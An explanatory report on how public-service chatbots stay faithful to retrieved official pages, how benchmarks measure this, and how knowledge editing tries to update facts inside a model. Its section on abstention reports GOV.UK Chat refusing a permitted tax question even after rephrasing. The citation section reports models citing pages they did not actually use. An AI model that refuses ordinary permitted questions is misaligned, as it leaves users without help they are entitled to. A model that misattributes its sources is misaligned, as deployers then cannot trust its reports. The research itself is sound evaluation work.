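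Whether this risk is worth taking depends on how reliable the pages are. Suppose a model's memory of benefit rules is right 70% of the time, the official page is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. The page is right and the memory wrong in 0.98 × 0.30 = 29.4% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.02 × 0.70 = 1.4%. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the page about 95% of the time. If the text instead comes from a web page that is right only 60% of the time, that figure falls to 39%, and the service would do better to trust the model's memory.

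The errors are not fully independent in practice. An old page and an old model can contain the same outdated rule, so there is no conflict to detect and the source fully supports the chatbot's wrong answer. None of the methods in this section would catch this error, which can only be prevented by keeping the collection up to date.

A public service should want its chatbot to follow the retrieved page rather than the model's memory when the page is authoritative for the user's place and period and answers the question. If a recently trained model contradicts the page, the page may be out of date, so the software could log the conflict for an editor without changing the answer. Telling users about every such conflict would mostly confuse them, since the usual cause would be the model's outdated memory. But if two official pages disagree and the chatbot cannot establish which one applies, it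 should tell users about the disagreement, show them both pages and direct them to the body that decides.

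## Whether answers stay true and complete to the text retrieved

A chatbot can retrieve the right page, follow it and still give a bad answer. In CIVI, models made about a quarter of their errors after the search had found the official page. They can add a detail that the page lacks, leave out a condition or link to a page that does not support the claim.

An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports every claim in it, and factually correct if the claims are true. It is complete if it includes every condition the user needs, and correctly cited if each link leads to text that supports the claim beside it. These invented answers about the Winter Fuel Payment for 2026–27 each have one property and lack another:

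| Answer | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "You need Pension Credit to get it", from a 2024 press release | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
| "At 70 and living alone, you get £200", when the retrieved text only explains how to claim | Factual correctness | Faithfulness |
| "You can opt out until 20 September", from the current guide | Faithfulness | Completeness: the telephone deadline was 18 September |
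| "HMRC takes it back if your income is £40,000", with a link to the Cold Weather Payment | Factual correctness | Correct citation |

### How researchers measure faithfulness

Researchers usually have a language model check the answer claim by claim, as in CitizenQuery-UK, but against the retrieved text instead of a reference answer:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose an answer makes four claims about the Winter Fuel Payment: the amount, the £35,000 threshold, who recovers the money, and that the payment arrives before Christmas. If the retrieved text supports the first three but does not mention Christmas, the score is 3/4 = 0.75, even if the payment does arrive by then.

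Some tools only penalise claims that the text contradicts. They would give the same answer a perfect score, because the text doesn't mention Christmas. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows that such scores can be misleading. Its systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieved text, but 0.978 without any, because there was nothing to contradict.

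Even under the stricter rule, a system can score high on average and still give many flawed answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports mean faithfulness above 0.96 for six versions of a system, each tested on 76 questions. GPT-5.1 both wrote and judged the answers, which may have raised the scores. Even if each claim did have a 96% chance of being supported, and errors were independent, an answer with ten claims would be fully supported only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰).

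### Results from FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, has 1,719 tasks on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Each task gives the model a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and an instruction to use only that document. The whole answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. It also fails if it is evasive, for example if it says "The company faced challenges" when the user asked why the company's revenue fell.

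Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published results for 15 models under the benchmark's second version. These are seven of them:

| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%. Newer models do not always do better. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored far below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro still had the best overall score across the four FACTS benchmarks, so a deployer cannot infer faithfulness from a model's general ability.

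The percentages are less trustworthy. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the answers, and Cheng and colleagues compared their judgments with human ratings of 320 answers. Gemini agreed with the human ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. People accepted about 79% of the answers, so a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with them more often than either model did.

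The researchers chose these two judges because they balanced both kinds of verdict better than the alternatives. But Gemini rejected 17% of the answers that people had accepted, and GPT-5 rejected 27%. If the judges are equally strict with every model, a model that never added anything to the document would still score only about 78%. The judges also accepted many answers that people had rejected, so the errors partly cancel out.

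The choice of judge also explains why older scores look better. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led under the first version with 83.6%. The tasks were the same, but one of the three judges then was Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, that model passed roughly 85% of the answers that people had rejected.

### Earlier evidence from RAGTruth and legal research tools

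People did more of this checking by hand before language models became the usual judges. For *RAGTruth* (2024), annotators read nearly 18,000 answers written from supplied text and marked the exact words the text did not support. The answers included summaries, replies to questions and descriptions of structured data. They came from six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, according to *LUMINA* (2025).

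Those models are now obsolete, but the annotations remain useful for training and testing software that detects unsupported claims. RAGTruth used them to train a fairly small model that detected such claims about as well as methods that prompted GPT-4. A public body could run such a detector on its own computers.

Commercial products provided early evidence that retrieval alone does not prevent false answers. Legal publishers had advertised that their research tools avoided hallucinations or provided "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports a preregistered Stanford-led test, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the results. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. This was less often than GPT-4, but a later version of the study, *Hallucination-Free?*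 (2025), called the providers' claims overstated.

These figures describe products from 2024. In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI tested three other legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that evaluators graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The result suggests considerable progress but does not update the Stanford figures. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent from the test.

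### Whether the retrieved text can settle the question

A model can also add unsupported claims because the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it contains all the information needed to construct a plausible answer to the question, even if that information is untrue. An outdated guide can therefore be sufficient and still lead to a wrong answer.

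*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example of text that is relevant but insufficient. The question is which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is supposedly named after. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is closely related but doesn't name the laboratory. Semantic search could easily rank such a passage first.

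A language model can check whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer a question before the chatbot answers it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not given the correct answers, agreed with human experts on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Joren and colleagues then used this check to sort questions from three standard test sets and see how models behaved when the text didn't contain enough information.

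The models often guessed. Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and to 66.1% with insufficient text. Larger models also abstained less once they had text to work from:

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

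Part of this decline is what retrieval should achieve, since the text answered some of the questions. Worryingly, though, models gave more wrong answers than abstentions in many of the tests with insufficient text. These models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but a deployer can repeat the test by removing the relevant page from a copy of its index.

When the retrieved text was insufficient, 35% to 62% of answers were still correct, depending on the model and test set. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right. In other cases, the model remembered the missing fact or worked it out. Refusing to answer whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers. A public service should accept losing more of them than a general assistant would, because it has no official text to support an answer that came from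 memory or luck.

Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency check with the language model's estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model uses both to predict whether an answer is wrong, and the software abstains when the predicted risk is too high. As a result, the share of given answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10%, depending on the model and test set. Training models to reply "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

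Information missing from the retrieved text is often elsewhere in the collection. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that drafts an answer, identifies what the retrieved text lacks and searches for it. The product answered 90.1% of 824 complex questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. If the retrieved text gave a payment's amount but not its deadline, a public-service chatbot using this method could look up the deadline before replying.

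### Citations added after the fact

A model can write an answer from memory and then cite an official page that happens to agree, so the link doesn't prove that the answer came from that page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a page that confirms it. The citation is correct because the page supports the claim, but unfaithful because the page had no influence on the answer.

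Nobody can detect this by comparing the answer with the page, so Wallat and colleagues changed the input and watched where the citation went:

1. A model answers a question from several passages and cites the ones it supposedly used.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that claim.
3. The model answers the question again. If it now cites the altered passage, it has probably chosen the citation by matching words.

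Researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite sources. When they added the words of the model's answer to a relevant passage it had ignored, it cited that passage 57% of the time. When they added the words to a random passage instead, it cited that passage 12% of the time.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found a lower rate. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

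This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on questions from RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model cited each passage without the planted words. The check exposed a flaw in a variant that plants words in a passage the model already cites for something else. The model cited those passages again 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited all of them before the change, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words drew the citations. Wallat and colleagues' 55% for a similar variant should therefore be treated with caution.

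Both experiments show that models sometimes choose citations by superficial resemblance. They do not show how many answers came from memory, because the model may have read the Ledger article the first time and only misplaced the citation the second time. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reports similar evidence from inside a model, obtained by copying internal signals between two runs of Llama 3.1 8B, one with a relevant document and the other with an irrelevant one. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The signals at the answer itself mattered less than expected.

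Rewarding a model for correct final answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained this way. Overall, the agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, and one agent's were slightly worse.

A correct link is useful to someone checking a benefit rule, even if the chatbot answered from memory. The deployer has more reason to worry, because an answer from memory will not change when the page does. The deployer can test for this by changing £200 to £210 in a private copy of the Winter Fuel Payment guide. If the chatbot still answers "£200" and links to the altered guide, the amount did not come from that page.

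### Conditions that GOV.UK Chat left out

Faithfulness scores count the claims in an answer, so they cannot detect a claim that is missing. The best public examples are two GOV.UK Chat answers from the tests by LITRG, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, about the house given to a sister and the £33,000 pension:

| What the answer told the user | What it lacked |
|---|---|
| House: no capital gains tax would arise | The rule that the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, and the warning that tax may therefore be due |
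| Pension, first line: "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" | The condition that total taxable income must not be above £35,000 |
| Pension, later: check whether your income is over the threshold | A place in the first line, where it would have qualified the "No" |
| Pension, link: the correct guidance | Nothing |

The house answer is the more serious failure. If the giver bought the house for £150,000 and it is now worth £250,000, the law would generally treat them as having gained £100,000, before any reliefs or costs. They could owe tax even though the sister paid nothing. LITRG's account does not show whether the search missed this rule or the model left it out. The chatbot uses general GOV.UK guidance but not HMRC's more detailed internal manuals, as LITRG later explained to tax advisers.

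The pension answer is correct if the pension is the person's only income. A complete answer could have been just as short while making clear that other income counts: "You keep it if your other taxable income is £2,000 or less." A faithfulness check might well have passed the original answer, since £33,000 is below the £35,000 threshold in the guidance.

GOV.UK Chat did better on a question about £5,000 of bank interest. It correctly said that people need to register for a tax return because of savings income only if that income is above £10,000, added that other circumstances might require one, and described how HMRC otherwise collects the tax. LITRG's overall impression was that the chatbot's accuracy on tax was below the 90% the government had reported for all subjects. But LITRG used a much smaller sample, limited to tax, and did not publish an accuracy rate, so its tests show weaknesses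 but not how common they are.

The consumer organisation Which? found similar omissions when it asked the chatbot about tax on rental income. The chatbot correctly explained that rent is taxable, that the first £1,000 is tax-free, when landlords have to report it and when they must register. It did not say that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses, that mortgage interest is not a simple deduction, or that new digital reporting rules apply to those with more than £50,000. If these seven points are the standard, the answer could score 4/4 for faithfulness but only 4/7 for completeness.

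When Which? asked directly about the digital reporting rules, the chatbot explained them in detail. It could therefore retrieve the missing information, but had not done so in response to the landlord's question. A user who has never heard of the rules would not know to ask about them.

### Clarifying questions, partial answers and abstention

More searching cannot reveal a pensioner's other income, because GOV.UK does not contain it. The chatbot could ask, "Is your pension your only taxable income?" This works well when one fact decides the answer, but some people will leave without replying. For the house, the chatbot would have to ask several questions, about its cost, its value and how the owner had used it.

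A partial answer avoids that delay. For the house, the chatbot could explain the market-value rule, add that the tax depends on the gain and any reliefs, and link to the guidance. The answer must state that condition in its first sentence. The user gets something accurate at once but still has to work out whether tax is due.

Refusing to answer prevents a wrong answer but gives the user the least help. Which? asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax and received replies such as "I cannot give advice". After another refusal, the chatbot suggested rephrasing the question, then refused the new wording too. Asking how to reduce tax is close to asking for advice, which the chatbot must not give, but it could have set out the published rules on gifts and thresholds and left the decision to the user.

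How often a chatbot abstains depends heavily on the model. Khan and Bhuyan gave their four related models the same passages and the same instruction to say "I don't know" when the passages were not enough to answer the question. The models abstained on 15% to 52% of questions. Changing the model can therefore take a service from answering most questions to declining about half of them, even if the instructions stay the same.

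Cheng and colleagues' search benchmark allows a rough estimate of what caution costs. It consists of difficult factual questions, and every model uses the same search engine. These are the results per 1,000 questions for two models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 838 | 118 | 44 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 698 | 80 | 222 |

Choosing Claude would avoid 38 wrong answers but lose 140 right ones. If an unanswered question does neither good nor harm, this trade is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 3.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good (140/38). A wrong answer about tax on a house could easily be that harmful, but one about a library's opening hours probably would not be. A public service therefore has good reason to set a stricter threshold for questions about tax and entitlement than for routine enquiries.

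## Editing single facts inside a model

All the methods described so far leave the old rule in the model's weights. Knowledge editing tries to replace it there. If it worked, a model trained in March 2025 would no longer contradict the current guide to the Winter Fuel Payment. Many editing methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

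### Finding where a model recalls a fact

ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". To find out where a model recalls the object, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on the same sentence. They call this causal tracing:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its internal signals.
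2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one of the clean signals, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that signal helps the model recall the fact.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one signal, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

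In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on average tracing results rather than a separate trace for each fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether tracing is a good guide to where an edit will work.

### Rewriting the fact

Each feed-forward layer contains a matrix W, a grid of weights that turns one vector into another. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table. The vector for the subject is the key k, and the result v = Wk is the value, which represents what the model recalls. An edit has to make the same key produce a new value v* while changing the results for other keys as little as possible. The solution is:

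Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled so that the key produces exactly v*. C is the covariance matrix, which shows which directions are common among the layer's keys. The researchers estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from the common directions. The added matrix has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

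ROME computes k by putting each of 50 short random texts before the subject and averaging the signals at the subject's last token. It finds v* by adjusting a vector step by step until the model predicts the new object. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit that places it in Paris.

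Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. With k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1), Λ is (−1, 1). The edit adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the new W has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Edited: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Unrelated: (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
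| Similar: (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The unrelated key is at right angles to the edited one, so its value stays the same. The similar key has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the edited key, so its value changes 80% as much as the edited key's value.

If the edited key stands for the Winter Fuel Payment, the similar key could stand for the Cold Weather Payment. An edit saying that everyone of pension age can get the Winter Fuel Payment could then lead the model to answer that pensioners can get the Cold Weather Payment without the benefits it requires. None of the studies in this section measured how similar the keys for different benefits are, but these two schemes have similar purposes, and ROME takes both keys at the same final word, "Payment".

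The covariance matrix can reduce this spillover, but sometimes it alters another fact. Suppose the text sample contains the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.8, 0.6) nine times. C then has rows (6.76, 4.32) and (4.32, 4.24), and the similar key undergoes only 19% of the change. But the key (0, 1), which the first edit did not affect, now produces (1.02, −0.02) instead of (0, 1). A real layer has many more dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid such side effects. Even so, minor British benefits probably appear rarely in a sample of Wikipedia, so the matrix would do little to protect facts about them.

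### The standard tests

Researchers usually check three things after an edit. Here the edit replaces the benefits-only rule for the Winter Fuel Payment with "everyone of pension age":

| Test | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | "The Winter Fuel Payment goes to" | The new rule |
| Rephrasing | "Which pensioners get the Winter Fuel Payment?" | The new rule |
| Locality | "The Cold Weather Payment goes to" | The same answer as before |

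ROME did well on all three. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, such as "the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine". With GPT-2 XL, the edit succeeded every time and carried over to 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the model rated the correct answer as more likely than the false one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the new fact, also succeeded every time but lowered the score on similar subjects to 40.4%.

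Under these scores, an edit counts as a success if the model assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the old one, even if the model would write something else.

### Many edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changes thousands together and spreads the changes over several layers. In each layer it adds:

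Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, and R contains the differences between their new and old values. C₀ is the covariance matrix multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the method protects existing knowledge. MEMIT balances old facts against new ones, so it does not force each key to produce exactly its new value. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the edited key would produce (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one.

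After MEMIT inserted 10,000 real facts into GPT-J at once, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the original prompts and 89.7% of the rephrased ones. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME made the same edits one after another, only 21.0% succeeded and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), is stricter about protecting other facts. It allows changes only in directions that the keys of those facts do not use, which mathematicians call the null space. A projection matrix P removes the rest of the change:

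Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, and I is the identity matrix. Since P turns every protected key into zero, the edit cannot change the values of those keys. In the example, protecting the similar key (0.8, 0.6) would leave only the direction (0.6, −0.8) for the edit. Protecting (0, 1) as well would leave no direction, so the edit would be impossible. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a milder form of this problem in real models, where the projection weakens an edit whose key resembles many existing ones.

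Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit succeeded 98.9% of the time and MEMIT 65.7%. But AlphaEdit's locality score was 67.9%, below the unedited model's 89.5%. In theory, AlphaEdit's protection is perfect, but only for the protected keys, which the researchers estimate from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. AlphaEdit also treats rarely used directions as free, because almost none are completely unused. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the resulting damage to existing knowledge and found that it grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

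### Storing edits beside the weights

GRACE avoids damaging existing facts by leaving the model's original weights unchanged. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a codebook attached to one layer. Each entry has a key, a replacement value and a radius. When a question produces a signal within a key's radius, the software substitutes that entry's value. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

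The radius determines how far an edit reaches. The keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 0.63 apart, so a radius of 0.5 excludes the similar key, while a radius of 0.7 includes it. If a new edit falls close to an existing entry with the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius. If the answers differ, it shrinks the radius and adds a second entry. If a rule changes again, a developer can easily withdraw the edit by deleting its entry from the codebook.

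WISE, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), makes a copy of one layer's matrix and edits the copy. A router then chooses between the two for each question. It measures how much the outputs of the copy and the original differ, and uses the copy if the difference exceeds a threshold learned from earlier edits. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2 7B after 1,000 edits:

| Method | Success | Rephrasing | Locality |
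|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| MEMIT-MASS, for bulk edits | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |

GRACE retained almost every edit but seldom applied the edits to rephrased questions. This would be a serious weakness in a public service, where people might ask about "the heating money" or "that winter payment for pensioners". WISE worked much better with rephrased questions but retained fewer edits.

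### Editing through the prompt

The simplest way to "edit" a model is to state the new fact before the question, as in "The Winter Fuel Payment now goes to everyone of pension age. Do I need Pension Credit to get it?" Researchers call this in-context editing. It changes nothing inside the model, and the effect ends once the input no longer includes the new fact.

Developers can put a single new fact before every question, but when there are thousands, the software has to find the ones relevant to each question. This is retrieval with short statements instead of official pages. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) presents LightEdit, which works this way. It selects relevant facts from retrieved information, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the model's original answer. The last step has the same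 aim as context-aware decoding. The main practical difference from GOV.UK Chat is that somebody has to write and maintain the list of facts, whereas GOV.UK Chat uses pages that departments already publish.

### Consequences that do not follow

A change to one fact usually changes others. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether edited models get them right and leave unaffected facts alone.

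The test favoured the editing methods because it included only successful edits and related questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and the older MEND averaged only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Logical consequences were especially hard when the subject was well known. With GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of them right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. This suggests that facts about the Winter Fuel Payment may be hard to edit reliably, because so much has been written about it.

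Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the model. With the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. Its failures were also less harmful because more of them were abstentions. In a sample of LLaMA's wrong answers examined by Cohen and colleagues, abstentions made up 71% of those from the prompt method and 45% of those from ROME.

An edit could make a model state the £35,000 threshold for the Winter Fuel Payment without changing its advice to a pensioner whose £33,000 pension and £2,500 in interest put them over it. The model might also still recommend claiming Pension Credit to qualify. The standard tests would miss both errors because they check only the edited fact and facts that should stay the same.

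### Lower success with realistic answers

The standard tests also give the model help it would not have in a live service. For *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 ordinary questions, edited the correct answers into models that had answered wrongly, and asked again. Six methods averaged about 96% under the usual scoring. When Llama 2 7B had to write its own answers, the average was 38.5%.

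Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts the next one. For example, one question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the correct answer is Horacio Coppola. If each name is one token and the model starts with "Hans", the test replaces this with "Horacio" before the model predicts the surname. The model may then produce "Coppola" and get half the marks for an answer it would not have given on its own.

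The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever comes next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating his name. Other edited models added false or irrelevant statements. With the cutoff, 95.4% of answers from Llama 3 8B edited with ROME were right, but only 47.8% were right when the model's output ended on its own.

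These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Results varied widely around the 38.5% average. ROME and MEMIT worked more than half the time for a single edit, while GRACE failed almost completely. The realistic test, like a public-service chatbot, puts instructions before every question, and these probably move the model's signal outside the radius of GRACE's stored key.

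After 1,000 edits by fine-tuning, the model answered only 7.2% of unrelated questions as it had before, even though fine-tuning otherwise looks like the best choice at that point. Yang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights and did not test editing through the prompt, which they acknowledge may do better.

### Thousands of edits

Repeated editing can ruin a model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two stages. At first, each edit slightly damages other facts, including earlier edits. Later, the model stops working altogether, sometimes because of a single edit. The first stage lasts much longer with MEMIT than with ROME.

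AlphaEdit delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced its main scores and then kept editing. With Llama 3 8B, success fell from 99.3% after 2,000 edits to 49.0% after 5,000. The score compares the new answer with only one alternative, so 49% is no better than chance. GPT-J fell to 48.3% but was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and the researchers could not explain why. Llama 3 8B also lost much of its general knowledge and became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

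AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, it succeeded 99.8% of the time with Qwen2.5 3B but less than half the time with Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Even the edited models with high scores often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the published code that explained some of this, but the incoherence remained after they worked around it.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that keeps the model much more stable as edits accumulate. It calculates each new edit so that the result matches inserting all the edits into the original model at once, which puts a fixed limit on how much the weights can grow. In the paper's worst-case comparison, weight growth is proportional to the number of edits when a method ignores earlier ones, and logarithmic when it protects them, as AlphaEdit does.

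They used it to make 10,000 separate edits to Qwen3 8B:

| Test | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: success | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| CounterFact: rephrasing | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| CounterFact: locality | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The model clearly still worked after the edits, but about half of the rephrased prompts failed from the start. The low locality scores are harder to interpret because the test questions may partly explain them. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that even an unedited Llama 3 8B scored 35.7% on one half of a similar test and zero on the other. The success score is also based on probabilities rather than on answers the model wrote freely.

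Researchers have begun to use stricter tests. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses freely written answers as one of its main measures. Until the more stable methods pass such tests, a high success rate after 10,000 edits is weak evidence that a chatbot would answer correctly about all the edited facts.

### Turning a conditional rule into edits

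ROME and MEMIT attach one object to each combination of subject and relation. "Michael Jordan plays basketball" fits this format, but most benefit rules have conditions. Someone who wanted to insert the main parts of the 2026–27 rule for the Winter Fuel Payment would need at least these edits, all with the payment as their subject:

| Relation | New object |
|---|---|
| Latest date of birth that qualifies | 27 June 1960 |
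| Amount for someone who lives alone | £200 |
| Amount for someone who lives alone and was born before 28 September 1946 | £300 |
| Income above which HMRC takes it back | £35,000 |
| Who keeps it despite a higher income | People on Pension Credit or another relevant means-tested benefit |

MEMIT does not accept two objects for the same subject and relation, so the relation has to include the age condition to keep £200 and £300 apart. This does not separate the edits inside the model, because ROME calculates the key from the subject alone. All five edits therefore have practically the same key, and a matrix can produce only one value for each key, so that value would have to represent all five facts. ROME's formula does not ensure that the £300 edit preserves the £200 one, and MEMIT would produce a compromise between their values.

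*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) addresses the problem of making several edits to one subject. Its method, RoSE, did better than existing methods over short sequences of edits, but after 40 consecutive edits its overall score was 64.9% with Qwen2.5 7B and 59.2% with Llama 3.1 8B.

Another option is to put the conditions in the subject, as in "a single pensioner in England with an income of £40,000". This gives each case its own key, but every possible income would need a separate edit. The threshold itself needs only one edit, but the model then has to add up the pensioner's income and compare it with £35,000. Meng and colleagues did not investigate whether ROME works for logical or numerical knowledge.

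An edit can also overwrite a past rule that people still need. Someone appealing against a decision from winter 2024–25 needs to know the benefits-only rule that applied then. The editor could include the winter in each relation, but most people asking about the current payment won't mention the year. Edits also work in only one direction, so teaching the model that HMRC takes back the Winter Fuel Payment does not ensure that it will list the payment when asked "Which benefits does HMRC take back?"

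### Who can edit a model

A public body that rents a closed model can only send it text and receive text back. It has no access to the model's weights, so it cannot use ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. It also cannot use GRACE or WISE, which have to intervene inside a layer. The Government Digital Service therefore cannot use any of the five as long as GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude. It could still add facts to the prompt. Because this method needs no access to the weights, Cohen and colleagues were able to test it on the closed model GPT-3.

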